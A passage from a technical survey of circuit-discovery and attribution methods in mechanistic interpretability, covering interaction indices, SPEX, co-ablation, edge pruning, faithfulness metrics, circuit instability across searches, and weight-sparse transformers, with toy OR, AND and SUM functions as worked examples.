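When there are no other components, the index equals the four-run interaction, which was −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for SUM. With more components, the index averages this interaction over contexts. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, samples contexts so that all sizes are equally represented. It treats a positive average as consistent with complementary inputs and a negative one as consistent with redundancy or suppression.

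The averaging can reveal redundancy that pairwise cross-interactions do not show. For min(1, x1 + x2 + x3), those interactions were zero because the third input stayed clean. The interaction between x1 and x2 is −1 when x3 is corrupted and 0 when it is clean, so the index is their average, −1/2.

But averaging can also hide an interaction. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are clean, and 0 otherwise. When x3 is corrupted, x1 and x2 combine like AND, with an interaction of +1. When x3 is clean, they combine like OR, with an interaction of −1. The average is 0 for every pair, as it would be for an additive function.

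*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives to measure pairwise interactions. It applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives input i a score, and the second measures how much input j contributed to that score. With exact integration from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score for the pair x1 and x2 is about −0.17 for OR, +0.17 for AND and 0 for SUM. It is also 0 for G, the additive function that integrated gradients could not distinguish from OR.

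Differentiating a ReLU network twice would miss the interactions in OR and AND, because these functions are piecewise linear and bend only at the corners. The user first has to replace the corners with smooth curves. The method also depends on the baseline, as integrated gradients does, and covers only pairwise interactions.

Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction to attribution patching was more accurate than Integrated Hessians on all nine tasks in their comparison. But the comparison covered only the effects of single components, so it is not evidence against using Integrated Hessians for pairs.

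### Assuming that few interactions matter

Measuring larger groups requires a stronger assumption because there are so many of them. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these groups matter, and searches for the combinations of inputs that best predict the output when inputs are randomly masked.

It rewrites the output f(S), where S is the set of inputs left unmasked, as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every group of inputs T:

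F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S)

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off inputs. For two inputs, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of their interaction, so it is −1/4 for OR, +1/4 for AND and 0 for SUM. Each single input has a coefficient of −1/4 in all three cases.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without computing them all:

1. It runs the network on a designed set of masks. The set sorts the coefficients into bins and reveals only the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
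2. It shifts the masks by flipping chosen inputs. Flipping input 1 reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains input 1 and leaves the others alone.
3. It reads the group off the pattern of signs. An error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy lines, makes this possible even when small coefficients disturb the signs.

SPEX takes about 20,000 runs to measure groups of up to five among 100 inputs. It works with around 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction indices were limited to about 20. Kang and colleagues report that it predicted the outputs of language models on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while SPEX identifies the two words together as a double negative.

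*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten by also assuming that a large interaction usually comes with large coefficients for its smaller subgroups. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the subgroups formed by leaving one input out of a large interaction also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX trains a set of small decision trees to predict the output from the mask, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. Decision trees work well for such nested interactions.

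Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a linear model did.

Both assumptions can fail. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present. The pair has a coefficient of −1/2, but the single inputs have coefficients of 0, which give no sign of the interaction. If a behaviour needs ten components at once, all 1,024 groups of those components have coefficients of size 1/1,024. Uniform random masks would leave all ten intact only about once in a thousand runs. Accurate predictions under such masks may therefore be weak evidence about a behaviour that depends on a long chain of necessary components.

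### Ablating a known set first

A researcher who has already found some important components can ask a narrower question: what becomes important if these fail? *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to answer it:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small.
2. In the intact network, ablate every other head on its own and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate the primary set, and measure the effect of ablating each other head as well.
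4. Subtract the size of the first effect from the size of the second, and rank the heads by this growth.
5. Ablate the primary set again, but hold the top heads at the outputs they had in the intact network. If they carry the recovery, performance should now fall further.

If x1 is the primary set, ablating it raises the effect of x2 from 0 to 1 for OR, lowers it from 1 to 0 for AND and leaves it at 1/2 for SUM. With a larger primary set, the change in a head's effect is the sum of its cross-interactions with every subset of that set. The method measures this sum directly, using 283 ablated runs per prompt to cover the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small. It does not separate the individual interactions, so it cannot show which members of the primary set a head backs up.

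The size of an effect in steps 2 to 4 is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its clean probability. This measure covers the whole output distribution, so the ranking doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The main test was whether the ranking recovers the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best attribution method applied to the intact network scored 0.665, and ranking heads only by their effect after the primary set was removed scored 0.758. Comparing effects with and without the primary set seems to matter more than how the effects are measured, since a gradient estimate that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

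But other measurements on the intact network identified the backups about as well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, although this second ranking requires knowing what name movers do.

The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. Holding those eight heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But a large drop doesn't prove that a head is a backup. Holding a set of heads chosen because their activity resembled that of the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.97, although the set contained only three documented backups.

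The researchers also scaled the name movers' outputs down to zero in steps of 25%. The average extra loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This rise is nearly linear and starts above zero, so the backups look more like the counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues than the dormant components the researchers describe. However, the figures are averages over eight heads, and could hide one or two that switch on abruptly.

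The result depends heavily on the primary set. Supplying only one or two of the three name movers worked about as well as supplying all three. Adding unrelated heads to the full set did not:

| Primary set | AUC for the backup name movers |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.94 |
| Name movers and one unrelated head | 0.92 |
| Name movers and four unrelated heads | 0.74 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.69 |
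| Wrong sets of three, matched for damage and depth | 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 0.36 |

The low scores for wrong sets are reassuring, because they mean the ranking doesn't merely pick out heads that respond to any damage. They also mean researchers have to find the right primary set some other way.

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests with four kinds of primary set, the rank correlation between the growth scores and the recovery each head carried averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the selected heads along with a primary set of induction heads did more damage than ablating random ones. But AtP*, which ranks heads without a primary set, did about as well on average.

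### Learning a mask over edges

Edge pruning looks for a small set of connections that can reproduce the behaviour on its own. As *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes, it freezes the network's weights and gives each edge a trainable number z between 0 and 1. An edge with z = 1 carries its clean value, and one with z = 0 carries a replacement, such as its value on the corrupted input. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to

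minimise the difference between the masked and original outputs, subject to 1 − |H|/|G| ≥ c

where |H| is the number of edges kept, |G| is the number in the full network, and c is the share that the researcher wants to remove. At the end, a threshold such as 0.5 turns every z into a decision to keep or remove the edge.

Because all the edges vary at once, training accounts for their joint effects. But a circuit needs only one input of an OR gate to reproduce the behaviour, and the objective doesn't determine which one training keeps. Intermediate values cause another problem. With z = 0.49 for both inputs, OR still outputs 0.98, but the threshold would remove both edges, reducing the output to 0. The method therefore draws z from a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 and 1.

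*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a modified version on a small transformer that continues interleaved time series. The circuits for two successive predictions were both accurate and shared no edges, which the paper presents as evidence of different mechanisms. The mechanisms may differ, but two searches for the same mechanism could also return different circuits when edges are redundant. Repeating the search for each prediction would help distinguish these explanations.

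A gradient-based filter can shorten the search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) removes edges with low attribution patching scores before training the mask, and warns that the threshold must be low enough to keep components that work together but have low scores, such as S-inhibition heads. The filter could also remove both inputs of an OR gate, and the later training could not restore them.

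Another option is to train a small network that predicts the mask from the transformer's weights. Tan and colleagues adapted such a method and recovered known circuits with a median AUC of 0.950 over edges, but only in transformers that researchers had trained to contain those circuits.

### Checking the discarded components

Kramár and colleagues check the components with low estimates to find out how large an effect attribution patching could have missed. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability p. They estimate each component's own effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it, so every run contributes to every component's estimate.

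A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the discarded components. In an experiment on Pythia-12B with a single prompt pair, the bound converged fairly early to the largest missed effect. In another experiment, with many prompt pairs and no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew.

The check assumes that effects roughly add. Suppose that x1 and x2 are the inputs of an OR gate, both are among the discarded components, and p is 0.05. Patching x1 changes the output only in the 5% of subsets that also contain x2, so its estimated effect is 0.05. This is close to its true single effect of 0, but patching both inputs would remove the whole output. A low bound therefore makes it unlikely that attribution patching missed a component that matters on its own, but it could still have missed a redundant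 pair.

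## How circuits are tested

To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and compares the resulting behavior with that of the full network. Most tests use versions of three criteria from Wang and colleagues: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the set of all components, C the circuit, and F(S) the average metric when the components in S are clean and all others are ablated. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full network, so that this gap is small:

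faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A circuit is complete if it also responds to damage as the network does. The researcher removes the same set of components K from both, and the results should stay close:

|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every K in C

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant components. For each component v in C, there should be some set K of other circuit components for which removing v makes a difference:

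|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large for some K

Suppose the function is OR, the input is (1, 1), and the circuit contains only x1. Ablating x2 leaves the output at 1, so the faithfulness gap is 0. To test completeness, let K be x1 and remove it from both the full function and the circuit. The full function still outputs 1 because x2 is intact, but the circuit outputs 0. The circuit is therefore faithful but incomplete, and a researcher who checked only faithfulness would miss x2.

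A circuit with both inputs meets all three criteria. It counts as minimal because x1 matters once x2 is gone. If the definition allowed removing only one component from the intact circuit, neither input would seem necessary, and minimality would conflict with completeness.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to check. The indirect object circuit has far too many sets K to test them all, so researchers can only search for sets that expose a large gap. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit did much better than a simpler faithful circuit but still failed the hardest tests.

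Researchers often report faithfulness as a share of the full network's performance. Hanna and colleagues use

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's metric, and b and b′ are the full network's metrics on clean and corrupted inputs. A high value can be misleading if the corrupted input favours the opposite answer. On a gender bias task in GPT-2 small, b was 0.88 and b′ was −3.22. A circuit with an average logit difference of 0 would show no overall preference for either pronoun, yet it would score 3.22/4.10, or 0.79.

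### Overlap with a known circuit

Another common test compares a new circuit with one researchers have already found. Their overlap is usually the number of edges or components they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For OR, the circuits {x1} and {x2} have an overlap of 0, although both are perfectly faithful. For AND, {x1} has an overlap of 1/2 with the correct circuit {x1, x2} but outputs 0 instead of 1.

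Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran circuits for one task on another. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") shared 58% of its components with the circuit for matching capitals to countries. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories, so a single overlap score can't predict both results. The category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

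Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87. But much of that correlation comes from circuits that share almost nothing and rarely work on each other's tasks. At moderate overlap, it matters more which edges two circuits share. The edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, for instance, is often essential.

### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness has its own weakness, which is that the score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect object circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference, and changed one choice at a time:

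| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert values from one corrupted input instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median well above 100%, even though this test most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit.

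A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%, while averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

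The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with unrelated names preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it too.

Miller and colleagues use a tiny compiled transformer, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x", to show that which edges matter depends on the values used to replace them. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on clean and corrupted inputs. Inserting its corrupted value therefore changes nothing, but inserting zeros breaks the computation. Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the correct circuit, which is why their algorithm seemed to do poorly with corrupted values. When Miller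 and colleagues counted only the edges that matter when corrupted values are inserted, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

A researcher should ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and report the type of ablation as part of the claim. Beyond that, there is often no single correct choice of ablation.

### Statistical tests

A faithfulness of 87% could be good or bad, depending on what one compares it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests, each of which starts by assuming that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against it:

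- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each outperform the other on about half the examples.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's score on an example should be unrelated to the full network's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

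They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing year ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are deliberately strict. Shi and colleagues also propose an easier test, which compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. They conclude that the circuits from trained networks are far from random. But two of the circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the network.

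The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A pass means only that the test did not detect a departure from the ideal, and it is less likely to detect one with few examples.

The minimality test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. In an OR gate with both inputs active, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both appear unnecessary. A circuit can therefore fail the test because it includes backups. This may have contributed to the result for the indirect object circuit, which has eight backup name movers.

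### Repeated searches find different circuits

A circuit also depends on the sample of prompts used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Méloux and colleagues, who found that the scores behind EAP-IG circuits vary a lot between inputs. The method's settings and the type of corruption can also change which circuit EAP-IG finds for the same model and task. Small changes in an edge's score matter because a threshold on that score determines whether the edge is kept.

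Makou and colleagues measured this instability for ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time. They ran it three times on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt. In Pythia-70M, 68 to 73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, compared with only 21 to 27% in Pythia-1.4B.

More data might not solve the problem, because several circuits can be equally correct, as {x1} and {x2} are for OR. A computation with ten steps in a row and two interchangeable edges at each step has 2^10, or 1,024, different circuits of the smallest size.

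In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues examined how common this is by training small networks on Boolean functions and checking every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Makou and colleagues, a single network contained several circuits that made no errors, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. When the researchers instead started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several different algorithms fitted the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

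Such an exhaustive search is impossible in a language model. Researchers can still take circuits that look different and test whether they behave differently.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten distractors. The five words then repeat, and the model has to predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a fifth condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. With five Pythia models and three samples per condition, ACDC produced 75 circuits.

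The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. One could easily conclude that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers took the core of edges that appeared under all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

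| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands, and the supposedly specific edges helped nearly as much on other words. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

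They also show how a common evaluation can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the graph from the discussion of path patching, b = 2a and Y = 3a − b, where a is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a circuit contains A → Y and B → Y but omits A → B. If a researcher ablates the omitted edge, b is 0 and Y is 3 instead of the correct value of 1. The coarser evaluation restores A → B because A has another edge in the circuit, so Y is 1 and the circuit looks perfect.

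Among the Pythia models, the coarser evaluation raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest and 0.85 in the largest. So very different sets of edges can look equally faithful because the evaluation fills in what they lack.

The evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words is fairly strong. The same tests did detect different mechanisms in six small transformers trained to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The circuits for these two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models also found broad transfer between frequency bands.

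It is less clear that all the circuits share one mechanism. For OR, {x1} and {x2} would each work on every input, but x1 and x2 could come from different computations. Good transfer doesn't distinguish one mechanism with interchangeable edges from several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with independent pathways but don't establish them. They also accept that ablating several circuits together would be a more direct test.

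Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, and usually to zero, so no working backup remained outside the circuit. This counts against fully separate pathways, but the pathways could still share an early bottleneck and differ after it.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they seem. First, the gains in the table equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, but edges shared by at least three of the five conditions also close at least 99% of that gap in all but the smallest model. Perhaps either group of edges is enough, just as either input can turn on an OR gate. Second, the good transfer would be unsurprising if the "specific" edges included some that other bands' circuits also contain.

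The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. But the most effective swaps were in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The swaps therefore show that the models represent the answer in the same way across bands, but not that they compute it the same way.

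In practice, a single search cannot identify the definitive circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Networks with a known circuit

If researchers build the network themselves, for example with the Tracr compiler, they can check a circuit against the one they put in. Compiled weights look unlike those of a trained network, so the InterpBench benchmark uses a new transformer trained to carry out the same computation with the same circuit. According to Tan and colleagues, this brings its weights closer to those of ordinary models.

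When the correct circuit is known, researchers can count the edges that a method missed or wrongly included, which no faithfulness score can do. The usual measure is the AUC over edges, but a high AUC can still leave many errors in a large network. If 68 of 32,000 edges belong to the circuit, an AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, about 1,600 wrong edges rank above a correct one.

Success on networks built from programs may not carry over to ordinary trained networks. Compiled programs passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, but no circuit from a trained network passed them all. There is also no reason for a compiled network to contain the backups and opposing components that training produces, and most Tracr programs have almost no interactions between components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured those interactions only in the compiled networks, so InterpBench's retrained versions may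 be somewhat more realistic, but their circuits still come from short programs.

If a method fails on networks whose correct circuit is known, it probably has a basic flaw, provided that the circuit is defined with the same ablation the method uses. Success shows that the method can find a circuit when there is a clear one. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

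### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, relies mainly on faithfulness. Its circuit-finding tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice and school science questions. The trained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though not every model is tested on every task.

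Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, so that it can't benefit from one well-chosen threshold. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the ideal CMD is 0. A circuit that outperforms the network therefore improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. For example, leaving out the negative name movers could raise f to 1.2, which would add 0.2 to the distance at that size. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that help with a task, and CMD to finding everything that affects it.

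Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG that blends the inputs performed best on average in the original comparison, and that other gradient-based methods were competitive. GIM, a modified form of backpropagation from Edin and colleagues, later achieved the best average on one of the scores.

These rankings measure how faithful each method's circuits are on the benchmark's tasks and with its ablations, but not how complete they are, since {x1} alone would get a perfect score on OR. The order can also change on other tasks. On the copying task, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%.

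Part of that difference may come from how the researchers turned scores into circuits. Makou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges, which can leave a circuit with disconnected pieces. Hanna and colleagues had used a greedy search because they found that taking the top edges gave less faithful circuits.

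## Whether sparser networks are easier to attribute

Searching for a circuit in an ordinary transformer means choosing among tens of thousands of edges, many of which are interchangeable. Some researchers therefore want networks with fewer connections. Whether this would make attribution more reliable depends on what a "dense" network means.

### Three senses of "dense"

A network can be dense because most of its weights are nonzero, because many routes through it are active on a given input, or because its routes interact strongly. A route is active if every local derivative along it is nonzero.

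The test functions show that these properties can occur separately. Suppose that 1,000 linear neurons each compute (x1 + x2)/2 and the output is their average. This network computes SUM. OR and AND each need only one nonlinear neuron with two inputs:

| | Nonzero weights | Active routes at (1, 1) | Interaction of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| OR | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 2 | 2 | +1 |

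Adding linear neurons or layers to the SUM network would not create an interaction. In the OR network, two connections are enough to create one, even though neither is active at (1, 1).

Having fewer weights limits how many interactions are possible. A neuron in GPT-2 small takes input from all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so 294,528 pairs of its inputs could interact. A neuron with four inputs has only six pairs, though any of those six interactions can still be strong.

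Many nonzero weights also have little effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", the direct connections between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the model's predictions raised its loss by only about 0.01. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes outweigh it, so it has only about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from "IN".

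The remaining network was still dense, since nearly half of the sampled virtual weights improved the predictions on average. Even routes that looked important could be misleading. One feature received large inputs from token positions both directly and through attention, but the two nearly cancelled, so their total was roughly constant. Anyone looking at only one set of weights would have wrongly concluded that position determines when the feature is active.

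### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained sparse language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again because the optimiser still computed gradients for all weights. The models also kept only about a quarter of their activations at each location.

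The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over small components: single neurons, attention channels, and individual dimensions that a block reads or writes. They trained the mask to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each component kept, and replaced the activations of removed components with their averages on the training text. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining components.

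At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's components severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the rest of the network did not contain a complete backup.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 components and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output.

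Even this small circuit should contain a strong interaction. Suppose the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the quotation mark, where the copied value is 1, and ablating the detector reduces that attention to 0.1. The output is 0.9 with both signals, 0.1 without the detector, and 0 without the copied value, whether or not the detector is present. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0 + 0 = 0.8, which is most of the output.

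Sparsely trained networks can still contain redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two attention layers wrote closely correlated signals to the same dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues removed the second signal and scaled up the first to simplify their description of the circuit.

The researchers also used the bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes. One of the circuit's heads averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the prediction could have failed.

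The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers most efficiently. For a fixed number of parameters, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues say the problem of scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is unsolved.

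They also tried to use sparse models to explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP block. During training, they penalised translation errors, as well as differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid networks that switch from one model to the other partway through.

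In one experiment, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The edits show that the dense model has directions corresponding to these signals, but not that it uses the same circuits.

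### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one.

Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for choosing "he" or "she". Learning the nonsense task would not have helped the model in training, so pruning had probably combined components that normally do something else.

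Some circuits for real tasks also failed on new sentences. In a simplified indirect object task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed.

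Layer normalisation is part of the problem because it amplifies the components that remain, as it does in self-repair. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training itself. He replaced ablated components with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The failures may therefore be less severe in the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used averages. But they had found a related weakness. Replacing supposedly irrelevant components with random values from ordinary text was a much harder test to pass than replacing them with averages.

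A commenter on Drori's post suggests that masks can remove important components when their effects cancel out. If so, the pruning depends on the same interactions that make single scores unreliable. The commenter recommends ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the components outside the circuit, so that the result doesn't depend on one combination whose effects cancel.

### Making a trained network sparser

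Researchers can avoid the cost of training from scratch by sparsifying an existing model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They added a gate between each pair of token positions in each head, which is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ converts the product of query and key into a number between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning then solves

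minimise Σ σ(q_i · k_j), subject to loss ≤ τ

where the sum gives the expected number of open gates and τ is close to the original model's loss. The fine-tuned GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Their target losses were only slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 and 2.29 instead of 2.25.

In the sparse models, circuits that explained 90% of the logit difference had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. However, Draye and colleagues chose the heads by patching them one at a time and keeping those with the largest effects. If two heads are redundant, as in an OR gate, both score low and are added to the circuit late, which makes it look larger. The smaller circuits could therefore mean that the behaviour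 needs fewer heads in the sparse models, that the individual scores rank heads more accurately there, or both.

The gates multiply the attention weights after the softmax, so they also leave one kind of interaction in place. A position with a closed gate contributes no value, but its attention score still reduces the weights of the other positions. The researchers' attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they cannot show this interaction. In those graphs, explaining 90% of an edge between two features took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model.

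*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, so that each intermediate unit reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, this gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoders did when both approximated the original model equally well. Exact factorisations with dense matrices lacked this advantage, so the sparse connections seem to matter.

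But fewer edges don't necessarily mean weaker interactions. If AB equalled W exactly, the network would compute the same function as before, and its heads and MLPs would interact in the same way, however few edges the new description had.

Pruning doesn't reliably simplify circuits either. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers and fine-tuned them to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the whole network had fewer. At matched fidelity, the average circuit used 15.0% of the nodes (units and channels) in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models.

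This is consistent with the result for language models trained with sparse weights, which had far fewer nonzero weights and could organise their computation around that limit. But it means researchers have to specify whether a "smaller" circuit has fewer nodes or fewer weights.

### Attribution scores in sparse networks

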